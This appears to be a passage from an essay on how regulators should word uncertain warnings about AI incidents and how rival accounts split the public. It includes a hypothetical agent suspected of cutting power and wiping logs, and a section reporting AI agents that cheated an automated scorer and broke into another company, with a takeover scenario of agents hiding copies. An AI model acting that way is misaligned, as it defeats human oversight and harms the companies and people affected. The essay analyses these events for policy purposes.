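Officials often hide their doubts because they expect that admitting them would reduce public trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts and figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Giving a numerical range made very little difference to trust in the figure or its source. A vague statement, such as that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower, reduced trust more, but the effect was still small. The experiments did not involve emergencies, so the results may not fully apply to a warning.

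In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants repeatedly decided whether to pay for salt to protect roads from ice, with advice from a forecast. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not make them noticeably more likely to follow the advice, but giving them the probability of freezing did, and it also improved their decisions. A false alarm may do less harm if people know from the start that the danger is unlikely.

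Words alone are a poor way to give a probability. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90%. When David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the panel's terms on people in 24 countries, readers generally took them to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meanings when the numbers appeared next to the words.

A warning, like a finding about the cause, should state confidence separately from probability, because recipients use the two for different decisions. Suppose login records due on Friday could raise the estimated probability from 3% to 50%. The networks should take cheap precautions now, but because the estimate could change so much, they should wait until Friday to decide whether to sign a contract to replace the agent.

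Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser (2018) suggest breaking confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people's estimates differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. In their experiments, each part affected national security professionals' decisions differently. "Low confidence" could refer to any of the three, so the regulator should say which it means.

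### The PHP leak

In October 2026 many website owners learned of a danger when all they could do about it was take their sites offline. Researchers had found two serious flaws in PHP, which about 70% of websites use. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on someone else's server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), OpenAI and the security company Calif both reported the main flaw on 11 August. The foundation worked in secret on a fix with the companies that distribute PHP, and planned to release it on 22 October.

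*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the secret got out. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, but could not release it sooner because distributors were still preparing the repair for their users. About five hours after the leak, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and people copied the video before Calif deleted it.

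Early the next day, the security company Chainguard released the fix before everyone else, which let attackers study it while other PHP users were still waiting (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up. The foundation had watched attack programs circulate the previous evening and found none that worked.

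One of the people who leaked the reference numbers had only wanted to alert others. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* quotes the user's apology, in which they said they had not known about any embargo. A confidential notice should therefore be marked confidential, with the date the confidentiality ends, because people will forward it to someone who wasn't at the meeting.

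If the release had gone to plan, website owners would have heard about the flaws and received the repair at the same time. Instead, the leak led companies and governments to take hundreds of sites offline. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) notes that many did so before the repair came out. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks were among the organisations that went offline.

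It is much less clear that the leak led to break-ins. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempts as early as 17 October, so at least one attacker didn't need the leak. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, one group's decoy servers alone had received tens of thousands of attempts by 26 October, but nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation. A researcher did record 35 successful attacks on decoys he had set up to be easy targets.

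People then argued about whether the alarm had been justified, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks a wave of mass hacks was largely averted. Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, doubts that precautions explain the mild outcome, because a huge number of neglected sites took none and still escaped. Greig cites a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses with versions of PHP too old to receive the repair. Looking at those who took no precautions is the same test as for the year 2000.

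Hunt's argument is good evidence that the flaws were hard to exploit, but it doesn't show that the warning was a mistake. The security firm Trail of Bits later built an attack that, according to its chief executive, worked reliably on ordinary servers, so a criminal group might have done the same. On 20 October nobody could know how long that would take. It is fairer to judge a warning by what the people who issued it knew at the time.

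### What to put in a warning

1. Say what the claim is and what kind of source made it. Recipients who hear the same story from a journalist next week can then recognise it, and won't mistake it for confirmation.
2. Say what you have checked and what you haven't. Otherwise people will assume that an official notice reports an official finding.
3. Say what to do now, and what not to do. A frightened operator without instructions may choose something more dangerous than the original threat.
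4. Give the time of the next update, and send it even if there is no news. Some people will take silence to mean that the danger has passed, and others will suspect a cover-up.
5. Say what would cancel the warning. This makes it harder for officials to keep it going out of pride, and tells anyone who has the missing evidence why it matters.
6. Correct errors as prominently as you made them. Palo Alto Networks' research group linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws on 23 October, and retracted this two days later in an update to a blog post. People who saw the claim in the news may never have seen the update.

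A first warning in the electricity example might look like this:

> This is notice 1, sent on Tuesday at 10:00 to the three networks that use this agent. It is confidential until we publish it. Keep it out of any system the agent can read. One person with inside knowledge of the network that failed says that its AI agent cut the power and wiped the logs. We cannot rule out a personal motive, and the agent's supplier denies the claim. We have confirmed that the power failed for nine hours, that the logs are gone and that you use the same agent. We have not confirmed that the agent caused the failure or wiped the logs. We think there is about a 3% chance that the agent caused the failure, but our confidence in that figure is low because it depends on one report, and a single recovered record could change it greatly. Copy your logs now to a machine that the agent cannot reach. For the next seven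 days, have a person approve every switching command. Do not switch the agent off because of this notice. We will write again by 10:00 tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing. We will cancel this warning if recorders in the failed network's switches show that the switches opened before anyone or anything sent a command.

The regulator describes the engineer only as someone with inside knowledge, because "a dismissed engineer" would identify them to anyone who worked there. It also mentions a possible motive, which the networks need to know to judge the claim.

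Suppose investigators then recover a recorder. Using the probabilities from the comparison of causes, a recorder showing that the switches opened before any command would reduce the chance that the agent was responsible from 2.9% to just under 0.5%. Below that point, human approval of every command is no longer worth its cost, so the regulator can write again:

> **Notice 7, Monday, 15:00, to everyone who received Notice 1.** You may share this notice. We withdraw our warning about the agent. A recorder shows that the switches opened before anyone or anything sent a command. The most likely cause is a faulty relay, which we are testing. We will publish the results on Friday. We think there is less than a 0.5% chance that the agent caused the failure, but our confidence is moderate because we have only one recorder. You can stop approving each command. We ask you to keep the copied logs for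 90 days because we do not know who or what wiped the server. We have no evidence that the person who raised the concern was dishonest.

When a regulator corrects a warning that gave the wrong cause, it should name another cause if it knows of one, because people find it hard to give up an explanation when nothing replaces it. In experiments by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read that flammable materials had caused a warehouse fire, and later that there had been no such materials in the warehouse. Many went on blaming the materials unless the correction gave them another cause. If the regulator doesn't know of another cause, it should say so and not guess.

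If the first notice has leaked, the regulator should send the withdrawal to every newspaper that covered the notice. It should also publish a yearly list of its warnings with the probability it gave each one. If it issues a hundred warnings at about 3% each and three turn out to be right, the whole record, including the 97 false alarms, is a sign that its estimates are good.

### Warnings between countries

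The three networks could be in three countries, and no equivalent of WHO currently connects their regulators. Britain has proposed a first step. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four parts: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is used for good. Under the second part, developers would quickly report incidents, and governments and the public would hear about the risks.

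The announcement doesn't specify who would receive the reports, how quickly, or what would happen to a report from an insider. The AI Security Institute, Britain's AI testing body, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, which may fill some of these gaps. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Britain could therefore end up asking other countries for reports that it can't yet compel from its own companies.

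There is a case for issuing a warning before the account is confirmed, because early warning matters more if prevention may fail. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

Burnham's remarks show how easily a public warning can claim more than the evidence supports. He said the speed and nature of a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry suggested that AI tools had enabled it. He gave his reasons and acknowledged that the investigation was still under way, as anyone issuing a warning should. But ordinary automated tools are also fast, so speed is weak evidence of AI.

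Other proposals deal with the form of the reports. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for describing AI incidents, with 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory. This would help regulators recognise when two countries had seen the same fault, but it doesn't oblige anyone to send a warning.

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By September, countries had agreed a treaty that requires a government to notify others at once if a nuclear accident could spread radiation across borders. Governments can rarely hide such an accident for long, because neighbouring countries can measure the radiation. They usually can't detect what an AI agent did inside another country's company, so an AI treaty would need to rely more on insiders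 and on companies that use the same model elsewhere.

WHO's rules would be a good starting point. Each country would have an office that answers at any hour, acknowledges a question within 24 hours and accepts reports from people outside government. If a government refused to help, the others could share the information they had. Countries should also promise technical help to whoever reports first, and avoid banning a country's AI products in response to an honest report.

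Rival governments would still have reasons to deceive each other. One might send a false warning to get another to switch off a useful system, or phrase its questions to learn how a competitor's model works. Governments could limit the damage by using early notices to request only easy, reversible steps, such as copying logs. The G20 includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, but leaves out most of the countries that use their models. If warnings went only to G20 members, a regulator in one of those countries might not hear of a dangerous agent until it had caused harm there, such as a power failure.

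## Preventing lasting factions around rival accounts

Suppose the regulator in the electricity example finally announces that the agent caused the blackout. Some people trust the regulator, and others suspect it of lying. Both groups have followed the news, and before the announcement they put the chance that the agent did it at 30%.

Merdes and colleagues set out how the two groups should respond under Olsson's model. Listeners do not know how reliable the source is, so they consider every possibility from a source that is always right (1), through one that is no better than a coin toss (0.5), to one that always states the opposite of the truth (0). M is their average trust, weighted by how likely each possibility seems to them. If P is their belief beforehand, their new belief is

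MP / (MP + (1 − M)(1 − P)).

The group with trust of 0.8 rises to 63%, while the group that suspects lying, with trust of 0.3, falls to 16%. Both groups heard the same announcement and calculated correctly. If a second, independent body with the same reputation confirms the finding, the first group rises to 87% and the second falls to 7%.

A group with trust of 0.5 would stay at 30%. So the regulator can stop suspicious people from moving the wrong way by convincing them that it isn't lying, even if they still think it is incompetent.

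The model is too simple because it gives a source the same trust whatever it reports. People ought to believe the regulator when its finding goes against the bias they suspect, for example when they think it is protecting the supplier and it blames the supplier's agent, or when they think it wants an excuse to ban AI and it clears the agent. The regulator should find out what people suspect it of, since that determines which of its findings will need outside support.

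### Moving apart on the same evidence

People who start with the same trust in a source can also come to hold opposing beliefs. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson 2020) gives an example in which Mary thinks a claim is 75% likely and John thinks it is 25% likely. Both think the source is probably no better than a coin toss. When the source first asserts the claim, neither changes their belief in it, but Mary now trusts the source a little more because it agreed with her, and John trusts it a little less. When the source repeats the claim, their beliefs move in opposite directions, and after 20 rounds Mary is almost certain that the claim is true and John is almost certain that it is false.

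Repetition should not count as new evidence, so this example exaggerates the effect. But Josefine Pallavicini, Bjørn Hallsson and Klemens Kappel (2018) found that simulated groups still split when members had to gather new information before repeating a message. They simulated 285 kinds of group, and all polarised to some degree. They concluded that the simulated people were not fully rational, because someone who meets disagreement should also lose some confidence in their own inquiries. Olsson replies that groups split even when nobody makes any inquiries of their own, so losing confidence in those inquiries could not prevent the split. He thinks groups split because people judge sources by whether they say what was expected, and allow for the possibility that a source is biased.

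Merdes and colleagues are uneasy about a model in which a listener's starting assumptions determine whether a report counts for or against a claim. If consistent liars are rare, people might form more accurate beliefs by ignoring the possibility that a source is one. That is good advice for dealing with strangers, but it is harder to give to people an institution has already misled.

Olsson also points out that a split can improve a group's average accuracy. Suppose the claim is true, and John starts out 10% confident in it and Mary 75%. If John's confidence falls to 0% and Mary's rises to 100%, their average rises from 42.5% to 50%. This should not reassure an institution much, because half the group is now certain of something false.

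Disagreement about what the evidence means can have the same effect as distrust. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. A test shows high cholesterol, and each becomes more confident in their own diagnosis. Both can be reasoning consistently if high cholesterol points to the first disease when blood sugar is low and to the second when it is high, and the doctors disagree about the patient's blood sugar. If they agreed on how probable the test result was under each disease, their beliefs would have to move in the same direction. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) similarly shows that people who reason consistently, and would have to converge on a single question, can move apart when they form beliefs about several questions at once.

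In a 1991 study by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that had been safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents became more certain that it was dangerous. Jern and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the supporters may have expected breakdowns and judged safety by whether they were contained, while the opponents may have thought a safe plant would not break down at all. When Jern and colleagues gave suitable models random probabilities, between about 5% and 12% of the models produced this kind of divergence, so it is not extremely rare.

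In the electricity example, a transcript in which the agent does nothing unusual could divide people in the same way. Someone who thinks the agent could not edit the transcript will see evidence of innocence, while someone who thinks it could may see a cover-up. Finding out who or what could write to the file might help them resolve this, but arguing about the agent's guilt won't help much.

### Distrusting people who disagree

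O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, built a model of honest scientists who share the same goal. The scientists choose between a treatment that works half the time and another that, unknown to them, works slightly more often. Each uses the treatment they think is better and shares the results with everyone. But they give less weight to results from people whose beliefs are further from their own, because they take disagreement as a sign of poor research.

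In one example, two scientists are 60% and 30% confident that a new treatment is better than the old one, which it is. After a good result, their confidence rises to 88% and 45%. Both are now closer to the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so the sceptic discounts the next result more heavily. The sceptic also keeps using the old treatment and so never produces evidence that might change their mind.

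Without this discounting, every simulated community eventually agreed, usually on the right answer. With it, about half split permanently, although O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking that figure too seriously because it depends on the simulation's settings. Communities split permanently only when people ignored those whose views differed enough from their own, or treated those people's results as evidence for the opposite. When everyone gave everyone else's results at least a little weight, they eventually agreed, though it took two or three times as long as with full trust.

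Their real example is Lyme disease. Allen Steere identified it in the 1970s, and later warned that doctors were diagnosing it too freely and prescribing unnecessary antibiotics. By the 1990s angry patients were sending him death threats. Doctors who treat "chronic Lyme" with long courses of antibiotics think that industry money has biased their critics, and the critics think these doctors are quacks. Randomised trials have found no benefit from the long courses, so the critics have the better evidence, but the other side discounts it because of its source.

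Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) describes a model by Fredrik Jansson and Anandi Hattiangadi in which people sort into camps when they judge a claim by who makes it. The Institute for Futures Studies' *How polarized groups form when we care more about who is speaking* contrasts this with judging a claim by whether its content fits what one already believes. Judging the speaker is often sensible, since few people can read an agent's transcripts for themselves. But it can also link people's opinions on unrelated subjects. If people trust someone about AI because they agree with that person about taxes, their opinions on the blackout will start to follow their opinions on taxes.

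Some sources also lead listeners to reject corrections. Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, imagine a listener who is 60% sure that a source is trustworthy. The listener thinks each story from the source is four times as probable if the source is trustworthy as if it isn't. After three stories, the listener is 99% sure, even if all three repeat the same material. The listener then dismisses other sources for contradicting the trusted one.

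The problem is worse when the writer of an account has an answer to every objection. If data from a recorder clears the agent, the writer can claim that the agent forged it. If an expert finds the data genuine, the writer can claim that the supplier paid the expert. Asher and Hunter prove that, under their assumptions, nobody can be sure of winning over a listener who believes such a writer by argument. The assumption they find weakest is that the listener accepts a new view only when they have no argument left against it. A listener who expects the writer's rebuttals to meet some standard can still come to reject the theory, for example by asking the writer to name a finding that would prove it wrong.

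### Reasoning, motive and loyalty

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone is trying to find the truth. But people may also believe what they want to believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, or say what their group expects of them. An institution needs to know which of these it faces, because better evidence will do less to persuade someone who doesn't want to hear it.

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) describes an experiment designed to isolate motivated reasoning. About 1,000 Americans estimated figures on subjects such as crime, each choosing a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate, and judged whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Because they had thought both directions equally likely, the message gave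 them no information about the source. Yet they rated messages that suited their political party 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful. The messages also tended to move their estimates further from the average. A second experiment a year later had similar results.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst proposes looking at whether people can predict how their own beliefs will change. A consistent person who is 30% sure that the agent did it cannot also expect that a month in an online group will leave them 60% sure. If they trust the group's evidence that much, they should be more confident already. *Rational Polarization* presents this as a problem for explanations of polarisation based only on different trust or background beliefs, because on standard assumptions any polarisation that people can foresee must be irrational. *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* argues that real political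 beliefs often change in foreseeable ways. Dorst concludes that the standard assumptions are wrong and that foreseeable polarisation can be rational.

Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a good test has to change people's motives experimentally, which he thinks earlier studies did not cleanly do. For example, a researcher could give some participants a financial stake in the supplier and see whether they then read the same transcript differently. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's updated political beliefs with those of an unbiased reasoner and found that more analytic people came closer to the unbiased reasoner's beliefs. This is some evidence against the popular idea that clever people are simply better at defending their own side.

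Loyalty is easier to detect because it affects what people say more than what they believe. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) paid Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by more than half. Some of the gap in ordinary surveys therefore came from people supporting their party.

A regulator could use these differences to find out why the public disagrees about the blackout:

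| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Different trust in the source | The groups move closer together when somebody both of them trust reports the same finding |
| Different background beliefs | They move closer together once they agree on a separate fact, such as who could edit the transcript |
| Motivated reasoning | They rate a welcome message as more reliable even when it gives no information about its source |
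| Group loyalty | Their answers change when they are anonymous or earn money for being right |

### Three readings of the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face produced at least three readings, although people mostly agreed that the agents had broken in.

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, gave her personal view that the incident was a warning of loss of control. Six months earlier, the worst public examples of cheating had mostly involved single agents editing a test or finding an answer file. Now over a thousand agents had organised themselves, and some had given up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from their experiments. She thought this was more than halfway from the earlier cheating to an AI takeover that began inside an AI company. In her scenario, agents hide a group of copies on the company's computers, bring newer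 models into the group, and gain influence as the company hands over more of its work. She expected agents to be capable of hiding such a group within about six months, but she wasn't predicting a takeover by then.

Her most worrying point is that these agents targeted the automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. The next group might be more careful. But "more than halfway" is an impression, since nobody knows how to measure how close a takeover is, and the later steps in her scenario have not happened.

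Other people saw a failure of testing and security. In their view, the agents were stuck on impossible tasks and cheated, as persistent problem-solvers do when there is no other way forward, and a properly isolated computer would have prevented the attack. The great strength of this explanation is that it leads to repairs companies can make now. It also needs no theory about what the agents wanted in general. But it explains how the agents could attack another company much better than it explains why so many of them chose to.

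These two readings are compatible, and researchers could test how much each explains. They could run similar agents on solvable tasks, then on impossible ones, in a sealed environment with a few fake openings that trigger an alarm. If the agents try the openings only when the task is impossible, bad test design explains a lot. If they also try them when an honest solution is available, better isolation would keep the agents in but wouldn't stop them from trying to get out.

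A third group thinks the danger is being hyped. The Daily Wire, a conservative American news site, argued this in September 2026, mainly about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. It accepts that the attack happened, calling it "both impressive and concerning". Its best argument is that nobody has explained how AI would get from breaking into a website to killing everyone, and that much critical infrastructure is physically separate from the internet. It also argues that frightening stories can make an AI company's product look powerful and lead to rules that keep out competitors.

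Companies do have that motive, but it explains little about the attack, because much of the damaging evidence came from outside investigators and the victim. The Daily Wire also infers that Coxon coordinated his resignation with Anthropic's backers, based partly on how quickly advocacy groups funded by the same Anthropic investor shared his post. But people who already agree often share the same post quickly without coordinating. Keeping an agent off the internet does not protect against a case like the electricity example, where the operator has given the agent control of the switches.

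Polls could show which reading spread, but only if they asked the same question before July 2026 and again between the attack and Coxon's resignation in September. His post reached a far larger audience, so a later poll would mix the effects of the two events. Earlier polls suggest that opinion can change without a disaster. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in August 2023, when the main event was the spread of ChatGPT. The share was still about half in 2025.

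### Do warning shots change minds?

A warning shot is an AI incident, less severe than the worst case, that people take as evidence of greater danger to come. Many people who worry about AI hope that one will persuade governments to act. They often cite Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Americans already knew about Soviet bombs and missiles, but the satellite made the danger feel real, and within a year Congress passed a major law to fund education in science and other subjects. Politicians also find it easier to respond to a visible failure than to a forecast.

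Sceptics reply that an AI disaster could instead persuade each country to build more powerful systems before its rivals do, much as Sputnik started the space race.

In August 2026, supporters of a halt to frontier AI development published a framework for judging whether a warning shot would work. The event must be likely, early enough to leave time for a response, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, and it must turn them against further development. It also helps if somebody has a policy ready. If each of the first seven conditions independently had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be only 21%. Meeting one condition probably makes the others somewhat more likely, which would raise that figure.

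The framework compares two cyberattacks. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little impression on most people outside the security field. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. The second attack was less sophisticated but affected daily life more visibly. The framework concludes that a suitable warning shot may never come, so governments should act on the evidence they have.

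Its condition about attribution is that people believe AI caused the event, whether or not it did. That describes politics reasonably well, but it is a dangerous goal for campaigners. A nine-hour blackout would be sudden and shocking, and the engineer's story would attribute it to AI. Campaigners for AI regulation would then have a reason to promote the story at 2.9%, and the supplier's friends would have a reason to ridicule it. Both camps could form before anyone had examined the recorder data.

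Some AI safety researchers argue that their field can make only so many alarming claims before people stop listening, and that nobody should manufacture a warning shot or inflate an ambiguous one. Suppose campaigners present 20 incidents as AI attacks when each has a 10% chance of being one. About 18 will turn out to be something else, and opponents will remember those. Setting triggers in advance would also help, if they cover ambiguous incidents.

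Research on mass shootings suggests that shocks can divide people as well as unite them. Benjamin Newman and Todd Hartman found that living near a mass shooting made Americans more supportive of gun control, whatever their party. David Barney and Brian Schaffner re-examined the question with more data and found that Democrats became more supportive and Republicans less so. Guns were already a party issue, and AI is becoming one in some countries. It may therefore be best to agree on how to judge an incident before it happens.

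### Douma

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town in Syria. Local medics and activists said government forces had dropped chemical weapons. The Syrian and Russian governments said the attack was staged. A week later, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites, before inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had reached the town. By the time the inspectors arrived, governments on both sides had committed themselves to an account of what happened.

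The OPCW's fact-finding mission published its final report in March 2019. It found reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon, but its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

Two of the organisation's inspectors disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer, examined the two gas cylinders found at the scene and thought they had more probably been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would support the claim of staging. The final report did not mention his assessment, which leaked in May 2019. Brendan Whelan, a scientist who worked on the interim report, had complained in 2018 that changes to his draft misrepresented the evidence. He argued that the traces of chlorine compounds were too small to prove a chlorine release, and said toxicologists had found the victims' symptoms inconsistent with the gas.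 WikiLeaks published his complaint in November 2019.

The OPCW replied that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding mission and that Whelan had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. It had also commissioned studies of the cylinders from independent experts in three countries, and these studies supported the report. Its director-general, Fernando Arias, said the two men "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". Their supporters responded that Henderson had inspected the cylinders in Douma himself and that the organisation was attacking the men without answering their arguments.

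In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, which did have a mandate to identify those responsible, reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. The team found that the evidence did not support the alternative that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medics who had denied the attack told AFP that officials had pressured them to do so.

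The OPCW's account is now much better supported than the claim of staging. But the OPCW's early replies relied heavily on who the dissenters were and when they had left, which has no bearing on whether an engineer's calculations were right. People who already thought Western governments controlled the organisation could treat these replies as more evidence of a cover-up.

Arias said Henderson's assessment was left out because it concerned who was responsible and so belonged with the later team. As a result, nearly four years passed before the OPCW published a full answer on how the cylinders got there. Including the assessment in 2019, with a technical reply, would have given Russia something to quote, but the leak gave Russia the same document along with a story about suppression.

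### What might help

Jern and colleagues' result is a reason to agree beforehand on what would count as evidence. Suppose the engineer and the supplier both accept the regulator's figures for how likely the switches' recorder is to show a command if the agent was responsible, and how likely if the equipment failed. Whatever the recorder shows, they then have to shift towards the same explanation. They should sign these figures before anyone opens the recorder.

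People don't always keep such promises. In 2011 the blogger Anthony Watts, a critic of mainstream climate science, said he would accept the Berkeley Earth project's findings on global temperatures even if they proved him wrong. When the project confirmed the warming, he rejected its methods. But its leader, the physicist Richard Muller, had also been a sceptic, and he publicly changed his mind. An agreement may still be useful if the most committed people break it, because everyone else can see who did.

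Broad questions are harder to settle this way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find the sources of their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. Long discussions hardly changed either figure. Even the best short-term question they found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. An institution should therefore ask rival camps to agree on a test of who cut the power, without trying to settle whether AI threatens humanity.

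Opponents can also investigate together. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on predictions and had independent laboratories test them. The results, published in 2025, challenged parts of both theories, but neither side abandoned its own. By then, over a hundred researchers had signed a letter calling one of the theories pseudoscience. The joint work produced useful evidence that both sides had to discuss, but it did not end the dispute.

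It might do more for the public, who can't check the evidence and have to decide whom to trust. For example, the group that fell to 16% after the regulator's announcement would rise to 42% if an investigator they trust at 0.8 had seen the evidence separately and reached the same conclusion. The regulator should let the group's own representatives choose that investigator, because the group may distrust anyone the regulator chooses as much as they distrust the regulator.

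Evidence beyond the Douma case gives some support for publishing dissents. In experiments by Michael Salamone (2014), people who disliked a US Supreme Court ruling were in some cases more willing to accept it when they knew that some justices had dissented, perhaps because they could see that someone had argued their side. A published dissent also lets readers check whether the majority answered it. The institution should publish the dissent alongside the majority's response, and give dissenters who have left a chance to see later evidence and change their minds.

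People can change their minds more easily when they give a probability instead of a verdict, because moving from 60% to 40% is less embarrassing than moving from guilty to innocent. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes (2019) found that people became more moderate in their political opinions after taking part in forecasting tournaments, where they gave probabilities and were scored on them. The participants were volunteers interested in accuracy, so the effect on the general public may be smaller. Probabilities also won't help with people who think the regulator made them up, unless it explains how it reached them.

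Fairly direct evidence supports keeping findings of fact separate from policy. In a study by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014), 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about rising temperatures when it came with a free-market solution, but only 22% did when it came with government regulation. They rejected the science partly because they disliked the remedy. If the regulator announces in one speech that the agent caused the blackout and that the government will ban such agents, people who oppose the ban will have a reason to doubt the finding.

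In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot make rules, and courts may not admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An investigator of AI catastrophes could work the same way, with a different body choosing the measures. Urgent precautions can't wait for the investigator's report, so the regulator should present them as a response to a risk. The boundary between the two bodies also needs care, as Henderson's assessment shows, and someone must be responsible for evidence that seems to belong to neither.

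All of these remedies can go wrong if the institution treats unequal accounts as equal. After Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested in 1998 that the MMR vaccine might be linked to autism, British news reports often presented the question as a debate between two sides, although the evidence was heavily against a link. Vaccination rates in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, though other things also contributed to the fall. An experiment by Derek Koehler (2016) shows how this kind of balance can mislead. He told people how many experts took each side of a question. When he added a comment from one expert on each side, people saw less agreement among the experts, even though they could still see the exact numbers.

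Treating the rival accounts evenly is reasonable early on, when the evidence is thin. Once the regulator thinks one account is 95% likely, it should say so in the first sentence of its report. The dissent can have its own chapter, with a reply, but its author should not get equal time at the press conference.
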